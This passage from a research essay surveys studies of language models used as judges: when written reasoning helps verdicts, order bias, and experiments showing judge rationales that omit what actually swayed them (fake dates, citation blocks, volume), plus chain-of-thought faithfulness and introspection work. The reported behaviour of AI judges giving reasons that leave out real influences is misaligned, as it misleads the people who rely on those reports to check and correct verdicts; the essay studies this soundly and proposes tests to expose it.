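Safety was the exception. Its pairs test whether a reply properly refuses a harmful request or needlessly refuses a harmless one. Thinking added almost nothing for the two smaller models, but a written list of criteria raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 72% to 84% and the 4-billion-parameter model from 84% to 95%. The list slightly lowered the smallest model's score, which was already near chance. The right answer depends on a policy, and a judge without that policy can't work it out by thinking for longer.

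*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern on three benchmarks with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Thinking helped most in maths and coding, but it helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. There was also less room for thinking to help the larger models, because they were already right more often without it.

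### Stability

Reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 91% of the time when the two replies were swapped, compared with 83% with thinking off. Nearly all of the improvement came from maths and coding (76% to 96%) and difficult chat (73% to 80%). On ordinary chat the figure was 95% either way.

The judges in the SAGE tests normally wrote an explanation before each verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, 10 of the 13 changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was swapped on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where the answers were close in quality, 7 changed their verdicts more often and 6 less often.

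The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the hard pairs, removing the explanation raised the instability of a mid-sized Qwen model from 0.413 to 0.649, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.467 to 0.349. The four judges that had been most stable barely changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that weak models need the explanation and some of the strongest don't. That is roughly right, though GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges, also became more stable without it. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are built to reason before they answer, so the instruction may have removed their explanations but not their reasoning.

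### How reasoning discards uncertainty

For judges that give scores, writing a short explanation first often makes the scores less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2024, GPT-4o and three much smaller ones. Each model scored two replies from 1 to 9, either separately or together in one prompt, and the researchers compared the probability-weighted averages of the scores. Direct scores were more accurate than reasoned ones in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered the four models, both ways of scoring and five sets of replies.

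Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a written line of reasoning commits the judge to one view of the reply. Write $r$ for a line of reasoning that the judge might produce and $v$ for a score. The overall probability of that score is

$$P(v) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(v \mid r)$$

When a judge writes one line of reasoning and then gives a score, the score reflects only $P(v \mid r)$, the probability of the verdict $v$ given that line of reasoning $r$. It doesn't include the other lines of reasoning the judge could have written.

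Suppose a judge scores two objections, X and Y, after writing an analysis of each. For X, it has a 60% chance of giving a 7 and a 40% chance of noticing something clever and giving a 9. For Y, it has a 60% chance of giving a 7 and a 40% chance of noticing a flaw and giving a 4. If the judge writes only the most probable analysis of each objection, both get a 7. Averaged over all the analyses, X gets 7.8 (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9) and Y gets 5.8 (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4), a clear preference for X. If the judge's direct probabilities reflect the same mixture of considerations, a direct score will show this preference even though the single reasoned scores are tied.

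The results fit this account quite well. On RewardBench, with replies scored separately, removing the judges' explanations raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the researchers used the average score, but only 1.4 points when they used the most probable score. If the explanations had simply made the judges worse, the two gains should have been about equal. However, nearly all of the 6.5-point gain came from the small models, which improved by 7 to 11 points, while GPT-4o improved by 0.6.

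The direct probabilities don't have to match the mixture, which is probably why maths is different. A model that judges two proofs without reasoning may give a probability of 0.5 that the first is better, even though nine out of ten careful checks would find the mistake in the second. In this case, reasoning adds information that the direct verdict lacked, and this matters much more than the uncertainty it removes.

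#### Small models and pairwise verdicts

When the judge had to name the better reply instead of scoring both, the small models were more accurate with the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 74% of RewardBench pairs with it and 69% without it. Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, was right on 70% with it and 49% without it. GPT-4o did slightly better without the explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) and slightly worse without it on MT-Bench.

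Scoring both replies in one prompt, with no explanation, avoided this problem. With this method, the small models matched or beat their own reasoned pairwise verdicts on RewardBench. Llama got 77% and Prometheus 71%. Wang and colleagues suggest that giving each reply a number works as a small reasoning step before the comparison.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports that ratings read from a model's probabilities match or beat ordinary written ratings on a range of benchmarks. Where those probabilities were badly calibrated, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could still produce useful ratings. This suggests that a model can contain information about quality that is missing from its written rating.

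### Judges that never write

Some newer judges can't give reasons for their verdicts. Two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares these two with fast, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before answering. The models judged how well a text met single criteria, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point, on about 5,000 items with human labels.

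Each decision model was compared with three reasoning judges on nine sets of texts, for a total of 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 and significantly less accurate in 4. The Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5. The reasoning judges cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models, and using more reasoning effort or more expensive judges didn't change the overall pattern.

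This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the decision models are separate models made for this kind of task. For 11 of Jev's comparisons, the data were also too noisy to show either a difference or a near-tie. But even after writing out their reasoning, the reasoning judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time on the errors that Jev was most confident about. Independent errors would have produced about 50%.

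Some of those shared mistakes may come from conventions that the human raters followed but nobody wrote into the criteria, rather than from faulty reasoning. On most of the criteria with graded levels, Jev and the reasoning judges were stricter than the raters. As with the safety policy, a judge could not discover such a convention by reasoning.

### Conceptual arguments

Rating a philosophical critique is partly like checking a proof and partly like applying an unstated standard, so the results above don't settle whether reasoning should help. Using a model's thinking mode made little difference in Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests. Out of ten pairs of models, thinking lowered the error in six, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest improvement was from 0.165 to 0.150, for a small Mistral model. Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the differences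 were well within the margin of error of about 0.02 for each score.

Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train thinking on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. A simpler possible explanation is that the models without thinking still wrote an analysis before their ratings, as Opus 4 did for position A, so the test compared a short analysis with a longer one. The test therefore didn't measure how good the models' verdicts were without any analysis.

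*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* comes closer to a direct test. These are the weighted pairwise errors for two models from 2026, where lower is better:

| Judge | Direct rating | Reasoned rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning reduced Qwen's error by 8% and Opus's by 23%. The post describes the evaluation as small and gives no margins of error, so Qwen's difference could easily be noise. Opus's larger reduction suggests that a strong model can now benefit from written reasoning about philosophy.

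The comparison is imperfect because each reasoned rating is an average over three separate attempts, which restores some of the uncertainty lost in a single line of reasoning. A single attempt would probably have done worse. The direct rating for Opus is also an approximation. Its probabilities aren't available, so the team turned thinking off, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers.

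Training on expert scores mattered far more for Qwen's accuracy than reasoning did. On one test set, the longest training run roughly halved the error of the ratings Qwen gave without reasoning first.

Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort, so their 2026 index doesn't show whether reasoning before the verdict improves it. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of current models' direct and reasoned verdicts on conceptual arguments, though one would be quite cheap to run.

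### Fluent reasoning can mislead

A judge model reads its own reasoning as text, and persuasive text can mislead it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied this with reasoning written by another model. A small Qwen model answered 500 factual questions and got 116 right. Other models then judged whether each answer was correct, first seeing the answer alone and then with the reasoning that had produced it.

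A copy of the same Qwen model, acting as the judge, accepted 191 of the 384 wrong answers when shown them without the reasoning and 329 when shown them with it. In one case, the reasoning about a music video started from the wrong album, and each step followed smoothly from the last until it reached the wrong name. A judge that didn't know the facts had little reason to object.

Seeing the reasoning had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It accepted 29 wrong answers, down from 110, apparently because it could detect mistakes in the reasoning. It also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11, but its overall accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, however, all the judges, including Claude, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

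Accuracy alone can hide this problem. On a set of easy maths questions, where 470 of 500 answers were right, the small Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 75% to 95% once it saw the reasoning. But it was now accepting almost every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12.

Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to see what the judges responded to. Inserting true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false facts made them reject it even more often. It makes some sense to reject an answer because of false statements, but an irrelevant true sentence only makes the reasoning less fluent, which is poor evidence that the answer is wrong.

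They didn't test judges on their own reasoning, but something similar probably happens there. Once Opus 4 had written its case for position A, a low score would have contradicted it. The same risk applies to the material being judged, since a philosophical position often comes with a long, fluent argument, and a weak judge may reward the fluency.

People can also choose worse after giving reasons. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with a panel of food experts, while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people focus on reasons that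 are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their original preference. Judging jam is very different from judging moral philosophy, and checking a proof requires reasoning, but the result makes it less surprising that a short explanation can make a model's scores worse.

### When to ask for written reasoning

Zhang and colleagues conclude from a set of individual cases that reasoning helps when a verdict needs explicit checking, is redundant when the better answer is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. They trained a program on examples with known answers to decide which comparisons are worth the extra computation. For philosophical positions, expert ratings would have to replace the known answers.

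The judge should reason in writing before choosing between the two positions about Aunt Dahlia, because the verdict depends on whether reporting a belief commits the speaker to it, which the judge can check. It should do the same when the verdict depends on whether an argument is valid, whether an objection misreads its target, or whether a claim contradicts something said earlier. A line of reasoning can start with a mistake and stay coherent, so it is better to sample several and average their verdicts.

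If two objections are both clear and correct, and the question is which is more insightful, there may be no intermediate step for reasoning to work out. In that case, it is reasonable to use a strong judge's probabilities without written reasoning, averaged over both orders of presentation, especially when there are hundreds of pairs to compare. A small model should score both objections or write an explanation before giving its verdict. If the judge lacks information about what the experts value, a list of criteria or some rated examples will probably help more than reasoning.

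Direct verdicts take little enough compute to collect in every case. Where a direct verdict disagrees with the reasoned one, either the reasoning turned up something the direct verdict missed or it led the judge away from a correct answer, and a person should review that case.

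## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that moved the verdict

A person reviewing a disputed verdict will probably start with the judge's rationale, but reading it doesn't establish whether the verdict was based on merit or whether the rationale gives the verdict's actual basis. These are separate questions. A judge might choose position B about Aunt Dahlia for its content but give "better organised" as the reason. Another judge might choose a position for its footnotes and praise them in its rationale. Researchers therefore use experiments to investigate both questions.

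### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether a feature influenced a verdict, an experimenter changes only that feature and asks the model again. If the verdict shifts by more than chance would explain, the feature influenced it. The experimenter then checks whether the model's rationale mentions the feature.

Suppose a judge picks position A over position B with probability 0.30, averaged over both orders to remove order bias. The experimenter adds an invented citation, "(see Harcourt 2009, chapter 4)", to the end of position A, and the probability rises to 0.55. The citation adds no argument, so on this pair the judge has responded to something other than merit. The rationale "Position A exposes the hidden moral premise" would leave out the citation. A reader given the rationale "Position A has better support in the literature" could see the problem and discount the verdict, though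 the verdict itself would be no better.

One rationale that omits the citation proves little. In 100 runs with the citation, this judge picks A about 55 times, and it would have picked A about 30 times without it. Even if its rationales included every real influence, only about 25 of those 55 would need to mention the citation. If none do over many runs, the rationales are leaving out a real influence.

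The test needs a control that adds an equally long remark with no source, which would show whether the judge favors longer texts. It also needs one that makes a relevant change, such as the switch to beliefs about racehorses, because a judge that never changed its verdict would pass the citation test.

### Influences that rationales leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six older models in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers, each pair to the same factual question, and 100 pairs of creative writing pieces, and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers attached a made-up date to each text, "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", then swapped the dates and asked again. In the table, "shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first text, and "mentions" is the share of rationales that referred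 to the dates.

| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentions | Creative: shift | Creative: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 pairs got a different winner when the dates were swapped. A candid judge would have mentioned the dates at least that often, but GPT-4o never mentioned them. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates there either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same measures, also found no justification that mentioned the labels.

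The dates moved Gemma's and Qwen's verdicts about as much on creative writing as on factual answers, but the models' rationales often mentioned the dates for factual answers and hardly ever for creative writing. Being up to date is a more plausible merit in a factual answer than in a story, so these models may mention an influence mainly when it sounds like a good reason.

The order of writing may matter too. The required output listed the choice before the reason, so the judges probably wrote their reasons after choosing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 summaries and found that both rankings and explanations changed with irrelevant labels while the texts stayed the same. A procedure called "proof before preference" markedly reduced the effect.

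Volume has nothing to do with how good speech is, but it also sways models that judge recordings. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges, five of which could compare two clips. All five preferred a recording played 6 decibels louder to the same recording at its original volume. Their average preference was 0.58, where 0.5 means no preference. Human listeners also preferred the louder clip (0.61).

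On other features, the judges differed more from people. They preferred a richer version of a sentence to a concise one with the same meaning at a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.55 for people. Adding silence to the concise clip or repeating its words didn't make it win, so the judges weren't simply rewarding longer clips. The judges also slightly preferred happy delivery to neutral (0.53), while people preferred neutral (0.41 for happy).

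The judges' rationales repeatedly used the same few terms, such as naturalness, prosody, intonation and clarity. In the rationales Huo and colleagues checked from one judge, words like "loud" and "quiet" never appeared. When two clips differ only in volume, a rationale that credits one with better intonation must be mistaken. The evidence on emotion is weaker because the check counted particular words, and "prosody" might refer vaguely to a happy or sad tone.

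### Reasons that sound respectable

When displayed citations influence a verdict, by contrast, the rationale mentions them and treats them as a merit. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave three judges pairs of answers with the same content. One question was whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers were "yes", with the same evidence, but one ended with a block of citations that repeated that evidence. The judges could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict.

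On 200 such pairs, GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 85.8% of the time and never picked the plain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the cited answer 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, and both called nearly all the rest ties.

Zhao and colleagues then varied what they added. When they added only the source titles, GPT-5.5 still preferred the longer answer 58.8% of the time. It preferred the plain answer 83.8% of the time when they added the evidence text without source labels, and 99.5% of the time when they added meaningless padding. So GPT-5.5 was responding to the appearance of having sources. The source titles alone had a weaker effect on Claude (28.2%) and DeepSeek (9.5%).

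When the cited answer won, nearly every rationale mentioned sources or citations, usually to describe that answer as better supported or easier to verify. But GPT-5.5 also mentioned them in 96.5% of its rationales for ties. A mention of the citations therefore didn't show whether they had changed the verdict.

Telling the judge to ignore citations helped, but it also made Claude less likely to favor the more complete answer. Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one without citations gave a complete chain of evidence and the one with citations left out a step. With ordinary instructions, Claude always picked the more complete answer. When told to judge correctness first and give no credit for citation formatting, length or polish, it did so only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties, even though the instructions allowed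 it to use completeness as a tiebreaker. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99%. Similarly, a judge told to ignore eloquence in philosophical positions might start to ignore clarity as well.

Another remedy worked better on these pairs. Each judge first rewrote both answers as plain records of their claims, reasoning and gaps, with no source names, and then compared the records. All three picked the more complete answer at least 97% of the time. This cost more than five times as much as asking once, and the judges may have done some of the judging while rewriting, since the records listed what each answer was missing.

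People give reasons in a similar way. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises the psychology, including Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements. They rely instead on general theories about what causes such judgements, so their reports are accurate when those theories are correct but not when the real influence isn't obvious, and they can even give reasons for choices they never made.

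The same paper separates describing an evaluation from identifying its causes. Someone who says "I chose this answer because it was helpful" may be accurately describing how the answer seemed, without knowing what made it seem that way. GPT-5.5's rationales could likewise be honest summaries. The judge rated the cited answer as better supported, and its rationale reported that but didn't mention that a block of repeated text was enough to produce the rating.

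### Coherent defences of wrong verdicts

A rationale can fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, along with people's preferences and their reasons. They tested 12 judges, which in some conditions wrote a rationale before each verdict. Human readers then saw 390 rationales without the questions or answers, and identified which answer each one favoured.

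When a judge disagreed with the human preference, the readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human preference from 2%. This is to be expected when a judge argues for an answer before picking it, but it means that agreement between a rationale and its verdict is very weak evidence that the verdict is right.

The content of the reasons was more informative. An automated comparison scored how much of the human reasoning each rationale covered. Scores averaged 21 to 23 out of 100 when the verdict disagreed with people and 36 to 39 when it agreed. This check works only if someone has already collected good human reasons.

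Ten of the 12 judges also favoured longer answers more often than people did. On overall quality, the difference was 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar. This is weaker evidence than a feature-change test, because longer answers may also differ in content.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring a rationale to name the real difference between the two answers. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer with one planted error, such as a false claim or a missing condition. Seven judges picked the better answer and gave a rationale. Another model then checked whether the rationale behind each correct verdict identified the planted error. Generic praise such as "more accurate" didn't count, and neither did pointing out some other fault.

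In a sample of 700 verdicts that correctly favored the answer without the planted error, 100 from each judge, 622 of the rationales (89%) named the error. The true figure may be slightly higher. A model checked the rationales, and a person who reviewed 120 of its checks disagreed with 10, each time accepting a rationale the model had rejected.

On 245 harder items, the scores ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores are very rough, with error ranges of 11% to 78% and 75% to 100%, because each comes from only a few rationales. Scores for correct verdicts can also make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini scored 75%, but it got so many items wrong that Li and colleagues estimate it gave both the right verdict and the right reason on only 20% of the items, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

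A judge can name the planted error even if the error didn't affect its verdict. It might favour an answer because it sounds more careful and then cite a fault in the other one. Correcting the error and asking again would help to separate these explanations. If the judge still strongly prefers the same answer, the error probably wasn't the main influence.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A rationale can leave out an influence and still be partly true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's answer depends on a huge number of small calculations, so a few sentences can't list everything that affected it.

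Zaman and Srivastava began by running the standard test on three small models. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In at least 80% of those cases, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then tested whether this reasoning had contributed to the answer, instead of drawing the usual conclusion that it was unfaithful.

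One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected it. In many settings, this happened for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations, and in one setting for 60%. Some of a hint's effect on the answer also came through reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so that reasoning was incomplete but still part of the cause. For example, a hint that the answer is copper might lead a model to write about how well copper conducts heat, and that text might then lead it to answer "copper".

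They also sampled the reasoning many times. Suppose that $n$ samples end on the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the professor's hint, this came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for the small model Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the omission in the professor's case is incompleteness, because the model does sometimes mention the hint.

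That seems right, but it doesn't much help somebody who reads only one rationale. If 8 of 64 samples mention the hint, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of seeing it in one sample and about a 91% chance in sixteen. Even though the model isn't systematically hiding the hint, seven in eight people who read a single rationale won't see it mentioned. It is therefore better to sample several rationales and collect the different reasons they give.

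Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and their argument applies mainly to reasoning that comes before the answer. A justification written after a verdict can't have influenced it.

### Asking a model for its weights

The studies so far mostly looked at what judges mentioned unprompted. Models might do better when asked directly how much each factor matters. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that the researchers knew but the models had never seen written down.

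They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. An option's score is the sum of its attribute ratings, each multiplied by its weight, and the chooser takes the option with the higher score. For example, Macbeth might weight ceiling height at +80 and natural light at −40. On those two attributes alone, a flat rated 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light scores 52, and one rated 0.4 and 0.1 scores 28, so he takes the first.

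Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices without stating the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate its weights, and separately asked the model to report them. The models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because each question came in a fresh conversation. Nor could they guess them from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

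*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a follow-up with the same design, defines two measures that keep the two questions apart. Write $p$ for the intended weights, $\hat{p}$ for the weights estimated from the model's choices and $\tilde{p}$ for the weights it reports:

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p) \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p})$$

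In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for decision performance and 0.54 for faithfulness, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.87 and 0.50. Reports from versions without the training had almost no correlation with the weights behind the trained models' choices (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models' reports contained information about their own choices.

After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half the choosers, the faithfulness of reports about the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Faithfulness also rose for preferences that the researchers had never trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result known for people is about 0.80.

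These results show that a model's reports about its own decisions can be informative, but not that the model examines a decision as it makes it. Plunkett and colleagues leave that question open. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the alternative, that training on the choices may also have stored a fact like "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model retrieves. An accurate stored fact is just as useful for predicting verdicts, but it would be less useful for explaining one unusual verdict, because it describes a general tendency.

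The task was also easier in one way than judging philosophical positions, because the researchers supplied the complete list of attributes. A model judging philosophical positions could accurately report how much weight it gives to clarity, originality and depth, yet still be influenced by a citation that nobody asked about.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For each choice, the model named the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the model named had the largest effect in the formula 61% of the time.

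That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because usually only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option. If the ratings were evenly spread, a model that named one of these favourable attributes at random would match the formula roughly 50% to 60% of the time. But results varied a lot between models, from 37% for GPT-5-nano, choosing software without thinking first, to 85% for GPT-5-mini, choosing policies after thinking. The higher figure is well above what such guessing would achieve. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a drug label's border, and according to the formula, such attributes hardly ever drove their choices.

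### Testing a stated reason

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that researchers treat models' reports as hypotheses to investigate, and a rationale is best used the same way. Researchers can use it to choose which feature to change first, but it is not a record of what caused the verdict.

Claude Opus 4's stated reason for giving position A 0.9 was that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief hides an "ought". An experimenter could test this by removing the "ought" and keeping the form of the argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie will marry Madeline, everything she believes is true, so Bertie will marry Madeline. Position A would then be plainly false, because the premise would contain no "ought". If the model still gave it about 0.9, the stated reason probably had little to do with the score. If the score dropped sharply, the "ought" probably did matter, even though the objection is mistaken.

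A rationale should also help people predict what the model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without seeing how those models had explained their first answer. Justifications written after the answer improved the predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 points for reasoning written before it.

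Much of that larger gain came from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. A fluent style didn't help much. When a model rewrote a plain statement of the most influential evidence as smoother prose, the benefit was about 2 points, compared with 10 to 17 for quoting the most influential sentence.

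Testing only the reasons given in a rationale can miss influences that it never mentions, so researchers also have to look for those. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search. One model proposes features that might matter, the system produces versions of each case with and without them, and a statistical test identifies the features that change decisions but don't appear in the written reasoning. In tests of seven models on three decision tasks, the method found known biases about gender and race in hiring, along with new ones about Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. For philosophical positions, the search could start with citations, length, technical vocabulary and the name of a famous philosopher.

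A reader can assess a rationale as an argument without knowing what caused the verdict. If the rationale points to a specific mistake in one position, the reader can check whether the mistake is there. If it is, the reader has a reason to reject that position, even if something else caused the verdict.

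## What could justify believing a verdict that comes without reasons

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers first asked how they knew, the nurses couldn't say. Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe this case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their study of when to trust experts' intuitions. A doctor who knew that the nurses were usually right would have had a good reason to start treatment on their word alone. A judge's unexplained verdict might likewise deserve belief if the judge is known to be usually right.

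Reliabilism, a philosophical view that Alvin Goldman defended in an influential 1979 paper, holds roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Most people can't explain how they recognise a face, but they are still justified in believing that the person at the door is their sister.

Laurence BonJour objected with an imaginary case. Someone has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence of it, and one day simply finds themselves believing that the president is in New York. The belief seems irrational even though the process that produced it is reliable. Some philosophers conclude that a believer also needs evidence that the process is reliable. The dispute makes little practical difference for judges, because without such evidence nobody could tell a reliable judge from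 an unreliable one.

It is harder to say which evidence counts, because every verdict belongs to several classes. A verdict on the two positions about Aunt Dahlia is an answer from a particular model, a verdict on philosophical objections, and a verdict on a short argument with a trick in it. The model might be right 95% of the time in one of these classes and 60% in another. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution. The most useful evidence is probably the model's record on cases that are difficult for the same reason as the new one, even if there are fewer of them. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on decision theory questions with correct answers, but that score is a poor guide to how well it rates objections to a decision theory.

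### When people's intuitions deserve trust

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite sides. Klein had studied experts who made good decisions under pressure. Fire commanders, for instance, usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Earlier, in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them.

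To their surprise, the two mostly agreed about when to trust an intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues a person notices go with particular outcomes. The person also needs a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting are regular enough, while the future price of a single stock is close to unpredictable. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where good play raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

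Both conditions apply fairly well to models. Neuroscience is regular enough that earlier papers can guide predictions of later results, and the papers report what happened, so training on them provides something like feedback. GPT-4.1 became much better at picking the more successful of two research ideas after researchers trained it on thousands of earlier pairs with known winners. Unlike a nurse, who can learn from each mistake, a model normally stops learning when its training ends. It will keep making the same errors after that, so the reliability of its verdicts depends on the feedback it had in training.

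Philosophical questions fail the feedback condition, since no event will reveal, for example, that utilitarianism is false. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that ethics provides less feedback than other subjects that are hard to check. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2035 yet, but forecasters can practise on shorter-term or older forecasts. In ethics, people can see which views have become widely accepted, but they can't check whether those views are correct.

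A model instead gets text by philosophers and ratings of its answers. These provide plenty of feedback about what philosophers write and what raters like, which may differ from what is true. The feedback on arguments is better, because experts largely agree about whether an objection misses its target, and a small amount of training on their scores improved one judge a lot. So a verdict on the two positions about Aunt Dahlia can rest on relevant feedback, provided the experts are right, but a verdict on utilitarianism itself can't.

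Human philosophers don't get this feedback either. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with a misleading appearance of age. If people can know such things, a model that imitates whatever makes this possible might know them too. The example shows that a belief can be knowledge even if nobody can check it directly. But belief in an old universe comes from habits of reasoning, such as preferring simpler explanations, that have worked on questions people could check. It is less clear that beliefs about ethics have this support.

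### Choosing a method by its record elsewhere

The same post describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman meant to provide such support for philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or general approach to reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers in maths, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the most successful AI, or a mixture of the best few, philosophical questions and trust the answers.

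The most accurate judge's record would justify believing its verdicts, so nobody would need to follow its reasoning. Somebody could try this on a small scale now by writing twenty sets of instructions for a language model judge, measuring its accuracy with each set on pairs of positions where the better one is known, and using the best set to compare philosophical positions.

Some evidence suggests that skill on checkable questions carries over to philosophical ones, since the models that did best on Cooper and colleagues' philosophical critiques were broadly the most capable. But thinking modes, which help model judges a lot with maths, made little difference on the critiques.

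The checkable questions might also fail to separate the constitutions that matter. Two AIs might differ only in how strongly they weigh the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. They would get the same scores in maths, physics and forecasting, because the difference never affects an answer there. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that getting ethics right may depend on having the right starting intuitions, but replies that a superintelligence would presumably lack common human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. This would remove some bad intuitions, but it wouldn't show which of two AIs is right when neither is biased in any recognised way.

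*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) gives a deeper reason why a good method might not carry over. Truths about geography form a system. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris. If a model's training text also contains the claim that Prague is west of Paris, one of the claims must be wrong. A model can therefore fill gaps and correct errors by looking for the most consistent picture.

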